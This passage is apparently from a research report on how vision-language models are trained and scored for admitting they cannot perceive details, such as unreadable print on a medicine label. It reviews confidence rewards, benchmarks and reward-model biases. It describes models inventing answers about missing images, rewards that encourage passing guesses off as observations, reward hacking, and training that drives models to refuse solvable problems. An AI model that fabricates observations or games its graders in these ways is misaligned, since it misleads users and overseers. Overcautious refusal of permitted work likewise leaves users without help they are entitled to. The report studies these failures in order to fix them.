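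Separating perception from reasoning can also help with training when the user never sees a confidence number. *PDCR* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) defines "confidence" as the probability that the model gives to the true answer, measured after each step of its reasoning. A step gets a larger reward if it raises this probability. Suppose the label lists a dose of 50 mg twice a day and the user asks for the daily total. Reading "50 mg" is a perception step, and doubling it is a reasoning step. The method distinguishes the two by measuring how much less likely each step becomes when a blank white image replaces the photo. It then compares each step only with others of its kind. Otherwise the reasoning steps, about 70% of the total, would set the scale for scoring both kinds.

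The benefit was small. Over seven benchmarks, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 51.5% with a reward for correct answers only, 52.2% when the confidence reward treated all steps alike, and 52.9% when it separated them. Sorting the steps at random gave 52.3%, so sorting them correctly added only 0.6 points. The method makes the model more accurate but doesn't teach it to report what it failed to see.

### How many answers the image leaves open

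*COMET* (Chun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides uncertainty differently, separating how many answers the question allows from how many remain plausible once the model has the image. "Is that a calico cat?" allows two answers, and a clear photo of a tabby rules out "yes". "What letter of the alphabet is on the bottle?" allows 26, and if the bottle is small and badly lit, the photo may rule out few.

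For each candidate answer, a model estimates the probability that it fits the image. Let $K$ be the number of candidates, $Z_1$ the average of these probabilities and $Z_2$ the average of their squares. The uncertainty is

$$u = \log K + (2\log Z_1 - \log Z_2)$$

The first term depends only on the question. If one letter certainly fits and the other 25 certainly don't, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are both 1/26, the bracket equals $-\log 26$ and the total $u$ is zero. If four letters fit equally well and the rest are ruled out, $u$ is $\log 4$. If all 26 letters fit equally well, the bracket is zero and $u$ is $\log 26$. In each case $e^u$ is the number of answers still possible.

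Open questions don't come with a list of candidate answers, so Chun and colleagues collect answers to similar questions from an existing dataset. They train a small add-on module to predict the uncertainty from the image and the question alone, before the model writes anything. The module was better than existing methods at identifying questions that models were likely to get wrong, including questions from VizWiz, the set of photos taken by blind people. They do not use its predictions as a training reward, although a developer could compare a model's stated confidence with them.

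The method can tell a vague question from an unhelpful image, but it does not identify the reason for a refusal. An out-of-focus photo and print too small for the encoder both leave many doses plausible. Telling these cases apart would still require a test, such as enlarging the print.

### Overconfidence from step-by-step reasoning

Developers could read a model's confidence from the probabilities it gives to the words of its answer, instead of asking it for a number. This works fairly well for models that answer at once, but step-by-step reasoning makes it unreliable, as Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) found in *The Cost of Reasoning*. They compared two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B, one that answers directly and one trained to reason first. The table shows how well three measures of confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones, where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance and negative numbers are worse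 than chance. Oxford-IIIT Pet tests recognition of cat and dog breeds, and MathVista tests mathematics with diagrams and charts.

| Measure of confidence | Pet: direct | Pet: reasoning | MathVista: direct | MathVista: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How decided the model is about the words of its answer | 0.735 | 0.086 | 0.413 | −0.056 |
| Probability of "yes" when asked if its answer is correct | 0.709 | 0.538 | 0.473 | 0.291 |
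| Agreement between ten sampled answers | 0.525 | 0.223 | 0.345 | 0.767 |

On MathVista, accuracy rose from 63.6% to 80.3% while the first measure became useless. According to Welch and colleagues, the measure failed because the model usually settles on an answer while reasoning, which makes the words of its final answer easy to predict whether or not they are right. To test this, they blanked out every mention of the final answer in the reasoning of 3,900 responses from a third question set, OK-VQA. The ranking score for the probability of the answer rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 the model had without reasoning. Blanking out the same number of random words raised it only to 0.210.

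Welch and colleagues recommend agreement between sampled answers as a more robust measure. This is good advice for mathematics, but on breed recognition the ranking score for agreement fell by more than half. Reading a label is arguably more like recognising a breed than solving a problem, and if a model cannot see the label and defaults to 50 mg, its sampled answers will all agree. Asking the model whether its answer was correct gave mixed results. Welch and colleagues did not test models trained to state their confidence, so their finding is stronger evidence against relying on word probabilities than against the methods of Damani or Xiao and colleagues.

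### Rewarding a description that is enough to answer from

The second proposal is to reward perception directly. *Vision-SR1* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) has the model write down everything in the image that it needs for the question, then reason and answer. The same model then receives the question and this description without the image. If it gets the right answer again, the description earns a reward of 1. For the medicine label, "the label reads 50 mg" would earn the reward, but "a white box with a blue stripe" would not. Training computes the advantages for the two attempts separately, so the description and the answer each get their own credit.

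They trained three models on about 47,000 questions and compared the results with those of training that rewarded only the final answer. The figures are average accuracies over seven benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Answer reward only | Vision-SR1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 35.5% | 47.1% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.5% | 50.7% | 52.2% |
| Mimo-VL-7B | 44.4% | 46.0% | 49.5% |

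It is less clear that the models saw better. Li and colleagues also measured how often a model gave the right answer after a description that didn't contain enough information to answer the question, which suggests a shortcut through language. By their averages, the description reward cut this rate from 10.4% to 9.4% for the 3B model and from 10.1% to 9.8% for the 7B model. But the plain average of the seven rates they report for the 7B model is 8.7% with and without the reward. They caution that some gains from this kind of training may come from better use of shortcuts.

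The check can also reward a guess. A model that can't read the print can write "the label reads 50 mg" in its description because that is the usual dose. The second attempt will repeat the figure, and if it happens to be right, the description earns full marks. The model has still invented the figure, but putting it in the description rather than the answer makes it look more like an observation.

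*Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning*, by Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), takes a stricter approach. It checks perception first and halts the training update for a question if the model fails, so the model isn't rewarded for reasoning from something it misread. The paper reports a gain of 6.6% over ordinary GRPO on MathVerse, a set of geometry and graph problems. But halting the update also means the model gets no training in admitting the failure.

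### Rewarding certainty that comes from the image

*VES-RFT* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model for becoming more certain when it has the image. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which for a yes/no question is 1 bit when both answers are equally likely and 0 when the model is sure. Suppose a model is asked whether a photo contains a fork, and it gives "yes" a probability of 50% without the photo and 90% with it. The entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47, so the model earns a reward of 0.53. A separate reward checks the answer against labels of the objects in the photo, because otherwise the model could earn points by being confidently wrong.

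On LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model from 2023, accuracy on questions about whether an object is present rose by 4.9 percentage points, and the share of captions that mentioned an object not in the picture fell by 12.8 points. An online summary of *VES-RFT* describes an ablation in which both rewards lowered that share, the correctness check more than the entropy reward. The share was 42.8% with both, 47.6% without the entropy reward and 51.0% without the correctness check.

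The entropy reward made little difference on yes/no questions, where accuracy was 87.0% with it and 86.0% without it. This may be because the drop in entropy depends only on the photo and the question, so every answer sampled for that question receives the same bonus, which cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's average. In captions, the drop depends on the words of each caption, so the bonus can favour one caption over another.

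The supplementary materials for *VES-RFT* include a test on blurred and partly covered photos. F1, a score that penalises both missed and invented objects, was as follows:

| Model | Clean: before | Clean: after | Degraded: before | Degraded: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 80.4 | 85.6 | 60.2 | 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 70.9 | 85.6 | 54.8 | 60.5 |

The trained models remained better on poor photos, but the degradation still lowered LLaVA's score by about 20 points and Qwen's by about 25. The models had to answer yes or no each time, so the test doesn't show whether they could tell which photos were too poor to judge.

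Looking carefully can also make a model less certain. Suppose a model is 80% confident in a dose of 50 mg from the wording of the question alone, but the packet in the photo is labelled 100 mg. After reading the label imperfectly, the model might be 70% confident in 100 mg. Its entropy has risen from 0.72 to 0.88 bits, and the formula in the online summary counts any rise as zero. The correctness check would still reward the right dose, but the entropy reward would give no credit for using the photo, even though users most need the model to look when the packet is unusual.

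### Why calibration may last longer than trained refusals

The main argument for both proposals is that models keep improving. When a model is trained to say it cannot perceive something, that answer can become false with the next encoder, and a developer who keeps rewarding it teaches the new model to deny an ability it has. A reward based on outcomes doesn't depend on examples of such answers.

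Suppose a model reads small print correctly 20% of the time and has learned to state 20% confidence. After an upgrade, it is right 95% of the time. Under Damani and colleagues' formula, its expected reward is now 0.34 if it still states 20% and 0.90 if it states 95%. Further training therefore raises its stated confidence, and nobody has to relabel the photos. Damani and colleagues suggest that their method may have carried over to new subjects partly because confidence keeps adjusting as accuracy improves during training. The case for better perception is even simpler, since a user who asked for the dose would rather have it than a well-judged refusal.

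The argument works against fixed labels for what a model can't do. It is weaker against the ternary reward, which under GRPO also adjusts to the model's current ability. It also applies only while training continues. If a developer swaps in a better encoder but doesn't retrain the confidence estimates, the model will read well and still report 20% confidence.

### What the user can do with "30%"

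A user can't tell from a confidence number what to fix. "50 mg, 30% confident" could mean that the photo is blurred, that the print is too small for the encoder or that the model received no photo and is guessing. Separate confidence numbers for the image description and the answer are more useful, since low confidence in the description at least suggests a problem with the image, but the user still can't tell which of these problems it is.

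Models will also be unable to perceive some inputs, however well a developer rewards perception. A text-only model can't learn to see a photo, and training can't bring back detail that a system loses when it shrinks a photo before encoding it. Better hardware will let systems keep more detail, but some print will always be too small for them to read.

Rewarding perception can do harm when the model can't read a photo. Suppose Vision-SR1 samples eight descriptions of an unreadable label. Six give wrong doses, one gives the right dose by luck, and one says that the dose is too small to make out. Only the lucky guess earns the description reward, with an advantage of +2.65, while the honest answer gets −0.38, the same as the six wrong doses. Developers could prevent this by removing photos the model can't read from the training set, but they would first have to identify them.

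Confidence rewards are gentler on an honest model but don't favour admitting incapacity either. If an admission without a dose counts as a wrong answer with zero confidence, it earns 0. A guess that is right 5% of the time, honestly reported with 5% confidence, earns 0.0025 on average. The difference is tiny, but it always favours giving a dose, and a hurried user may read the dose and skip the confidence figure. An app can hide every answer below a set confidence, but the user then gets a refusal without a reason.

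## Do graders, reward models and preference data undervalue admissions of incapacity?

Whether developers need any of these schemes depends on how their current scoring treats a model that says it can't read the label. The scoring undervalues this admission if a response that serves the user worse, such as an invented dose, scores higher. Good evidence shows that tests, reward models and training methods undervalue expressions of doubt in this way. Hardly any of that evidence concerns incapacity, so conclusions about models that can't read small print are mostly drawn from experiments with deleted images, hedged answers and unsolvable mathematics problems.

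### Passing an image test without the images

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested how leading models from late 2025 responded to questions about images that were never attached. The test, Phantom-0, has 200 questions in 20 categories, such as reading a licence plate or interpreting a chest X-ray. A response counted as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any doubt. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When asked for the number on a licence plate, Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas plate, BYR 3342.

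Telling the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, a common instruction in image tests, made this worse, and most of them then produced mirages 90–100% of the time. The companies' own chat products noticed missing images more often than the same models did through the API, but a line stating that the message had one attachment seemed to remove this advantage.

These are failures to report missing evidence, the problem OpenAI targeted by training on impossible tasks. The benchmark experiments in *Mirage* are more relevant to small print, because in both cases the grader has a correct answer that a blind guess can match.

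Asadi and colleagues tested four models on six widely used benchmarks, with and without the images or videos. Without them, the models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy on average. The figure ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks and was highest for medical ones. These ratios somewhat overstate what the models could do without the images or videos, because random guessing also earns points on a multiple-choice test. The table therefore includes the score for random guessing. Its scores without images are calculated from the reported numbers of correct answers.

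| Benchmark | Random choice | GPT-5.1: no images | GPT-5.1: images | Gemini 3 Pro: no images | Gemini 3 Pro: images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 25% | 47.9% | 76.0% | 44.6% | 81.0% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (clinical cases) | 20% | 43.9% | 65.5% | 37.9% | 77.8% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 20% | 43.8% | 61.5% | 32.1% | 68.8% |

On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 scored 51 points above chance with the images and 23 points above without them, so it kept about 45% of its advantage. The paper also states that every model's score without images was larger than the gain from adding them. By these counts, that isn't quite true of Gemini 3 Pro on the two medical sets, but its scores without images are still well above chance.

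Such a test discourages honesty. Suppose a model can see the relevant detail in 80 of 100 images and answers those 80 questions correctly. For the other 20, it can admit that it can't see the detail or guess. If its guesses are right 48% of the time, as GPT-5.1's were on MMMU-Pro, guessing raises its score from 80 to about 90.

Kalai and colleagues showed that accuracy scoring rewards guessing, but the incentive can be much stronger for questions about images than for obscure facts. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday will be right about once in 365 attempts, so it gains almost nothing by guessing. The wording of a question about an image, and the answer options, often make the answer much easier to guess. With a 1-point penalty for errors, GPT-5.1's guesses on MMMU-Pro without the image would lose slightly, averaging −0.04 points each. The same penalty would not deter guessing on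 yes/no questions, where random guesses average zero points.

The models also had no permitted way to abstain. The prompts for five of the six benchmarks required them to select exactly one answer, and the prompt for the sixth limited them to one to three words. A model that reported a missing image would therefore have broken an instruction as well as lost the point.

When GPT-5.1 answered questions without their images, it scored lower if it was told that the image was missing. Asadi and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt saying that the image had been removed and asking for a best guess with a reason, and accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 did better without the added sentence in 23 subject categories, worse in 5 and equally well in 2. They explain that a model that acts as though it has the image uses hidden patterns in the questions, which it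 doesn't use when it guesses openly. This is tentative, since they tested only one model and the added sentence also asked for a reason. If they are right, a model that recognises it can't see the image can score lower even when it goes on to answer.

Training can teach a model to score well on questions about images it cannot see. The researchers fine-tuned a small text-only model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays from the ReXVQA dataset, with the X-rays removed. On a held-out test, it beat all the leading multimodal models in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning, but a model trained by reinforcement learning on the same questions could exploit the same patterns in the text.

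The proposed remedy is to delete every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This removed about three quarters of each benchmark. On the remaining 240 MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images was only 15.4%, down from 61.5% on the full set. A model that ignored the images and repeated the answers it gave without them would score zero on these questions, because it got all of them wrong the first time. Cleaning removes most of the reward for guessing, but it doesn't reward a model for admitting that it can't see the image, since a wrong guess and an admission both score 0.

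### The refusals that image benchmarks credit

Some image benchmarks do give credit for abstaining. *MM-SAP* (2024) gives it for questions that go beyond the image. *MoHoBench* (2025) asks unanswerable questions about images, so the right response is to refuse, and it checks how well the model explains its refusal. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* also gives some weight to the model's reason.

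All three give credit for refusals when evidence is missing. As under the Abstain-R1 reward, a photo with small print would count as answerable, so admitting that one can't read the print would earn nothing. This probably puts refusals for incapacity at a disadvantage to refusals for missing evidence, even if nobody decided that they deserve less.

A judge that reads the explanation may not solve the problem. *MoHoBench* uses OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge and gives it a caption in place of the image. If a model says that the print is too small, the judge can't check this from a caption that mentions "a white medicine box".

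Another judge's prompt shows how a truthful admission could be penalised. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a large vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-235B, to detect reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing the task properly. Under the prompt, a response counts as hacking if it refuses unnecessarily where the reference response gives a normal answer, or if it collapses into a short stock refusal, though the prompt warns that not all refusals are hacking. The wording suggests that these criteria are mainly aimed at excessive caution about safety, and they are sensible for that purpose. But the reference response for the small print would be "50 mg", and nothing in the prompt describes what the answering model can see, so the judge would probably treat "I can't make out the dose" as an unnecessary refusal.

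### Reward models and hedged answers

Researchers can test a reward model by giving it two answers to the same question and comparing the scores. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) did this in *One Bias After Another* with five reward models for text, including the one that led the RewardBench2 leaderboard at the time. The questions came from four sets covering school mathematics, academic subjects, general facts and assorted reasoning tasks. They compared direct answers, which began "The answer is", with hedged ones, which began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is".

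If $r$ is the score, $C$ a correct answer, $I$ an incorrect one and $U$ the added hedge, a good reward model should satisfy

$$r(C) \ge r(C+U) \ge r(I+U) \ge r(I)$$

Expressing doubt should slightly lower an answer's score when the answer is right and raise it when the answer is wrong. The table shows how often each model ranked the hedged answer higher, as an unweighted average over the four question sets. The "after" columns show the result of a correction described below.

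| Reward model | Wrong hedged over wrong direct: before | After | Right hedged over wrong direct: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 34% | 46% | 40% | 49% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% | 60% | 28% | 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% | 64% | 53% | 74% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% | 70% | 52% | 75% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B (leaderboard's top model) | 5% | 60% | 46% | 72% |

When both answers were wrong, the top model ranked the more confident one higher about 95% of the time. It ranked a hedged right answer above a direct wrong one less than half the time, and the hedge alone lowered that figure by 27 percentage points. A language model trained against these scores would learn to leave out the hedge whether or not its answer was right. The bias isn't universal. On the general-facts set, AllenAI's model ranked the hedged wrong answer higher 63% of the time.

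The correction is simple and needs no retraining. Much as Itai and colleagues did for abstention, Fein and colleagues computed a direction $d$ for hedging, here from the reward model's last-layer activations on hedged and direct answers, and scaled it to length 1. If $h$ is the list of activations for a new answer, they replace it with

$$h' = h - (d \cdot h)\,d$$

before the model computes its score, which removes whatever part of $h$ lies along that direction. Mean accuracy on RewardBench2 was 70.1% both before and after, so the models remained just as good at ranking ordinary answers.

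The correction also showed that the top model had some information about which questions were difficult for it, though its bias against hedging had nearly hidden this. Before the correction, the model preferred the direct form of a right answer 98% of the time on questions where it could rank right above wrong, and 94% of the time on questions where it couldn't. Afterwards, the figures were 65% and 39%.

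Corrections of this kind can also remove useful information. In a related experiment, Fein and colleagues attached the labels "low", "medium" and "high" confidence to answers and measured the correlation between the label a reward model preferred and whether it could pick out the right answer. Removing the directions for these labels at full strength raised the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B from 0.18 to 0.39, but lowered it for Skywork-Llama-8B from 0.35 to 0.13.

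The measured bias against hedged answers makes it plausible that reward models also undervalue admissions of incapacity such as "I can't read the print", but we can't infer from it by how much. Unlike a refusal, a hedged answer still contains an answer. Reward models also learn from examples in which judges preferred the refusal of a harmful request, so they may score the wording of refusals quite differently from the wording of doubt.

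Correcting the bias against hedging also wouldn't make a reward model accurate about incapacity. If "the print is too small for me" lies partly along the hedging direction, the correction raises its score as much when it is false as when it is true. There may not yet be a benchmark that makes multimodal reward models choose between an accurate admission of incapacity and an invented answer.

### Refusals in public training data

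Reward models learn from data, so the bias could begin there. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum and colleagues collected 8,650 refusals from public datasets used for instruction and preference training, and sorted them into 16 categories. Several of these correspond roughly to the grounds used in this report.

| Category | Example of a request the model declines | Closest ground |
|---|---|---|
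| Modalities | Draw a picture of a cat | Incapacity |
| Skills | Multiply 987,654 by 123,456 | Incapacity |
| Knowledge cutoff | Name the winner of a recent championship | Knowledge |
| Training data limits | Give the model number of a particular laptop | Knowledge |
| Missing context | Find the nearest restaurant, with no location given | Missing evidence |
| Unknown information | Give the colour of Alexander the Great's eyes | Missing evidence |

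The last four fall under a broader heading, missing information. Small print doesn't clearly fit any of these categories. "Modalities" covers the channels through which a model can send or receive information, and a vision-language model does have a channel for images. "Skills" is closer, but its examples are calculations. The omission is understandable because the refusals come from text datasets, with more than half from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

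The proportions in the collection can't show how common each ground for refusal is in ordinary training data. Von Recum and colleagues started from known refusals and searched for similar texts, which favours refusals like the ones they started with. They say an unbiased survey would require several people to label a large random sample, which they considered infeasible. The collection also consists of single responses rather than pairs, so it can't show whether judges preferred an honest admission to an invented answer.

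Some public datasets filter out refusals because their makers want models that refuse less than commercial ones. This probably makes admissions of incapacity rarer, since a filter that searches for phrases such as "I cannot" will delete "I cannot see images" along with refusals on safety grounds. A model trained on the filtered data has fewer admissions to imitate, and may still have plenty of examples in which the assistant went along with an impossible request. Zhang and colleagues found that such examples made up about 7.5% of one instruction dataset.

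Labelling refusals by the reason for refusing was also difficult. Four annotators independently labelled 501 refusals, and agreement between pairs ranged from 0.42 to 0.59 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. All four used the same single category for about 27% of the refusals, but for 10% they used four or more categories between them. They agreed more about missing context than about incapacity. The most common label made up 64% of the labels given when it was "missing context", compared with 53% when it was "modalities" and 52% when it was "skills".

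Part of the disagreement arose because von Recum and colleagues had deliberately included unusual cases in the sample, and part because the source data was muddled. But many refusals also gave no reason, so the annotators had to infer one from the request. GPT-4o, given a description of the categories, did no better, matching the annotators' most common label 51% of the time. Newer models would probably do better, but no judge can reliably identify the reason for a refusal that says only "Sorry, I can't help with that."

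Existing data can't supply the labels needed to reward refusals according to the reason for them, so developers would have to create the cases themselves, as they do with deleted photos.

### How reinforcement learning removes refusals

Even if a model learns to admit its limits from good examples, later training can undo this. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small open models by reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. A correct answer earned 1, and anything else, including "I don't know", earned 0. This scheme is close to the binary reward in *TruthRL*, under which models almost never abstained.

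All four models refused unanswerable questions less often after training, even though their prompts included an explicit instruction to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. On mathematics problems that people had written to have no solution, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% before training and 8% after it. The other three models' refusal rates ended at or near zero. The researchers call this drop in refusals the hallucination tax.

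They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote these by deleting a key fact, making a condition vague or introducing a contradiction, among other changes. Only "I don't know" earned a reward of 1 on these problems.

| Model | Unanswerable maths refused: ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable | Unanswerable factual questions refused: ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable | School maths correct: ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable |
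|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% | 90% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% | 80% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% | 83% | 79% |

The three larger models changed greatly with a modest loss of accuracy, but the smallest barely changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training.

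A short calculation helps to explain the effect of the mixture. Let $q$ be the probability that a problem is unanswerable, and $p$ the chance that the model solves it if it is answerable. Refusing earns $q$ on average and answering earns $(1-q)p$, so refusing pays when

$$q > (1-q)\,p$$

Suppose a model solves half of the answerable problems but can't tell which ones are unanswerable. If 10% of problems are unanswerable, always refusing earns an average reward of 0.10 and always answering earns 0.45, so the model should always answer. High refusal rates at this proportion suggest that the larger models learned to detect at least some of the flaws. If 50% are unanswerable, always refusing earns 0.50 and always answering earns 0.25, so the model should always refuse. At that proportion, average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for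 Llama.

The result on factual questions looks the most impressive, since the models had trained only on mathematics. Song and colleagues take it as a sign that the models had learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. But they tested only factual questions that have no answer, so a model that had started to refuse most factual questions, answerable or not, would also score close to 99%. The labels in the new training data were also imperfect. Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's problems and found that about 13% did not meet their standard for an unanswerable problem.

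None of this directly rewards an admission of incapacity. If a problem has a solution that the model can't find, "I don't know" earns 0, the same as a wrong answer. But a model is rarely certain that a problem has a solution. Suppose it estimates a 10% chance that a hard problem is flawed, and has a 5% chance of solving it if it isn't. Refusing then earns 0.10 on average and answering earns 0.045, so the reward for spotting flawed problems also encourages refusals on solvable problems that are too hard for the model.

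The same thing could happen with photos. If a tenth of the labels in training are too blurred for anyone to read, a model that can't distinguish blur from small print may learn to refuse both. That would be better than inventing a dose, but training wouldn't reward the model for saying which problem it had. The model would also stop refusing small print if it learned to recognise blur reliably, since a sharp photo with small print counts as answerable.

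### Matched refusals as a test

Tests, reward models and training methods clearly penalise doubt, but nobody seems to have compared incapacity refusals with other refusals while keeping everything else the same. A developer could do this with the medicine label by always asking "What dose is printed on this packet?" and giving the model no photo, a photo too blurred for anyone to read, or a sharp photo whose print a person can read but the model can't. Separate tests with enlarged crops would confirm that the model can't read the small print.

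For each case, the developer would write four answers: a refusal that gives the true reason, one that gives a false reason, one that gives no reason, and an invented dose. The same reward models would then score all four. The refusals should have the same length, tone and offer of help, because reward models also react to these. Fein and colleagues found that AllenAI's model picked the right answer to a mathematics question over a wrong one 81% of the time when the right answer was concise, but only 56% of the time when it was wordy. A refusal with a detailed explanation could therefore lose just because it is longer.

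The useful measure is how often a true admission beats an invented dose on each ground. If it wins 40% of the time on all three grounds, the reward model undervalues abstentions in general, and raising the score for all of them might be enough. If it wins 80% of the time when the photo is missing but 40% when the print is small, the reward model undervalues admissions of incapacity in particular. With 400 pairs for each ground, the standard error of the difference between two win rates is at most about 3.5 percentage points, so a 10-point gap would be fairly easy to detect.

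Small print raises a difficulty that the other two cases don't, because the reward model looks at the photo through its own encoder, which may be better than that of the model it is scoring. If it can read "50 mg", it may mark down an honest admission as laziness. If it can't, it may score the admission well but also fail to detect that an invented dose is wrong. The developer should therefore run the small-print cases twice, once with only the photo and the response, and once with a note that the answering model fails on print of this size. If the note raises the score of true admissions but not of false ones, the reward model lacked information rather than being biased against admissions of incapacity. Giving the same pairs to human judges, only some of whom know the true dose, would help show whether reward models learn to mark down true admissions from human judgments.

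## Can a model tell that it cannot perceive something?

A reward can only change what a model does with the information it has. Suppose a model can read the medicine label in one photo, but the print on the label in another is too small for it to read. If both photos produced the same activations, training could raise or lower how often the model refuses, but the rate would be the same for both photos under any reward. If the activations differ, training can teach the model to refuse when shown the unreadable label and answer when shown the other. This should be easier the larger the difference was before training.

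So the value of rewarding "I can't make out the print" depends partly on whether the model already has an internal signal that the print is unreadable. Several studies from 2026 looked for such a signal, and most found one that indicates when evidence is missing from the image.

### VAD-R: abstaining unprompted and judging when asked

*From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) compares what models do by default with what they can judge when asked. Its benchmark, VAD-R, has 1,852 questions about unedited photographs, and half of the questions can't be reliably answered from the photo. The test set has 150 questions of each kind. In one mode, the model received only the photo and the question. In the other, the prompt asked the model to say yes or no to whether a viewer could reliably answer the question from the image.

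| Model | Unanswerable: abstained when answering directly | Unanswerable: recognised when asked | Answerable: accepted when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight open models, average | 11.4% | 78.0% | 77.2% |
| Three closed models, average | 16.3% | 94.9% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open) | 23.3% | 96.7% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini (closed) | 11.9% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash (closed) | 22.5% | 96.7% | 76.8% |
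| Claude-Haiku-4.5 (closed) | 14.6% | 98.7% | 38.4% |

Part of the rise comes from models rejecting more questions of both kinds, because asking whether a question is answerable suggests that it may not be. Claude-Haiku-4.5 recognised nearly every unanswerable question but also rejected 61.6% of the answerable ones. Subtracting the rate of false rejections from the rate of correct ones gives a fairer measure, on which random judgement scores zero. Claude-Haiku-4.5 scores 37 points and GPT-5.4-mini scores 80, so both can distinguish the two kinds of question, but GPT-5.4-mini does it better.

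The gap also appears in reading, the skill closest to the medicine label. When asked, GPT-5.4-mini recognised all 21 unanswerable questions about text and symbols in the test set, but it abstained on only 29% of them when answering directly. Results were worse for counting, where no model without special training abstained on more than 13% of the unanswerable questions by default.

The way He and Chen built the benchmark probably inflates the models' scores. One model wrote the questions, and another, Qwen3.6-27B, checked 4,066 that were supposed to be unanswerable. He and Chen kept only the 926 that it confidently confirmed. This favours gaps that a vision-language model can notice, and Qwen3.6-27B's own score of 96.7% partly reflects agreement with its earlier judgments. However, a human expert checked 100 of the test questions and fully confirmed the annotations for 93.

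### What the probes found

He and Chen then looked for the same distinction inside two small models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 7B. They recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model wrote anything. They computed a direction that separates answerable from unanswerable questions, much as Itai and colleagues did for abstention, and scored each new question by how far along that direction its activations lay. In one late layer of the 3B model, a randomly chosen answerable question scored higher than a randomly chosen unanswerable one about 90% of the time.

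That figure came from direct answering, using a direction computed from prompts that asked the model to judge answerability. When the prompt asked for that judgement, the figure was 92%, so the model encoded nearly as much about answerability when the prompt didn't ask for it.

A probe can also succeed because the benchmark contains clues to the label. He and Chen checked for this by training small classifiers on only the question or only the image, neither of which should reveal by itself whether the image answers the question. On MM-UPD, an earlier benchmark, the question alone was enough for 90% accuracy. On the table problems in TUBench, another benchmark, the image alone was enough for 99.7%, because the makers had created the unanswerable versions by blanking out cells. Both classifiers scored about 48% on VAD-R, which is no better than chance. However, He and Chen had already removed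 questions whose wording let a probe on Qwen2.5-VL-7B predict the label, so another model might still find clues.

### Rep2Act: deciding before answering

Rep2Act is He and Chen's method for making a model act on this signal. The model first writes a decision, A for answerable or U for unanswerable, followed by its reasoning and its response. Training adds three penalties to ordinary fine-tuning:

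- A small classifier reads the late layers, where the two kinds of question separate best, and pays a penalty for predicting the wrong decision.
- The model pays a penalty unless its score for the right decision token is clearly higher than its score for the wrong one.
- The model pays a penalty unless the correct reasoning and response are clearly more likely after the right token than after the wrong one. This discourages it from writing U and then giving a dose anyway.

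If $v_A$ and $v_U$ are the scores for the two tokens, and $s$ is +1 for an answerable question and −1 for an unanswerable one, the penalty on the token scores is

$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - s\,(v_A - v_U)\right)$$

If a label is unreadable and A leads U by 0.4, the penalty is 1.4. The penalty falls to zero only when U leads A by 1. After training, the method decides by taking a weighted average of the classifier's probability and the token's probability.

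The 3B model rightly answered or rightly abstained on 86.3% of VAD-R questions, up from 56.7%, and the 7B model on 88.7%, up from 59.3%. Accuracy on three ordinary image benchmarks changed by less than 0.7 points. Much of the gain came from the penalties on the token scores and the continuation. The 3B model reached 73.0% without either penalty and about 78% with only one, roughly what ordinary fine-tuning on detailed explanations achieved.

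A model can be right to abstain and still give the wrong reason. He and Chen also tested an older method that uses the model's scores for its first word to predict whether a question is answerable, then begins any refusal with a fixed phrase ending in "because". With the 3B model, this method was right 81.3% of the time about whether to answer, but only 26.0% of its responses had the right content, meaning a correct answer or a correct account of what was missing.

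The gains also shrank on other benchmarks. On TUBench, the share of questions where the 3B model was right about whether to answer rose from 53.3% to 56.8%. On UNK-VQA, which uses altered images and questions, it rose from 50.6% to 55.4%. The model's answerability score ranked a random pair of questions correctly 93% of the time on VAD-R but 57–58% of the time on these two benchmarks. Both contain artificial edits that VAD-R avoids, which may explain part of the drop. Still, training seems to have brought out a signal for the kinds of missing evidence in VAD-R rather than for missing evidence in general.

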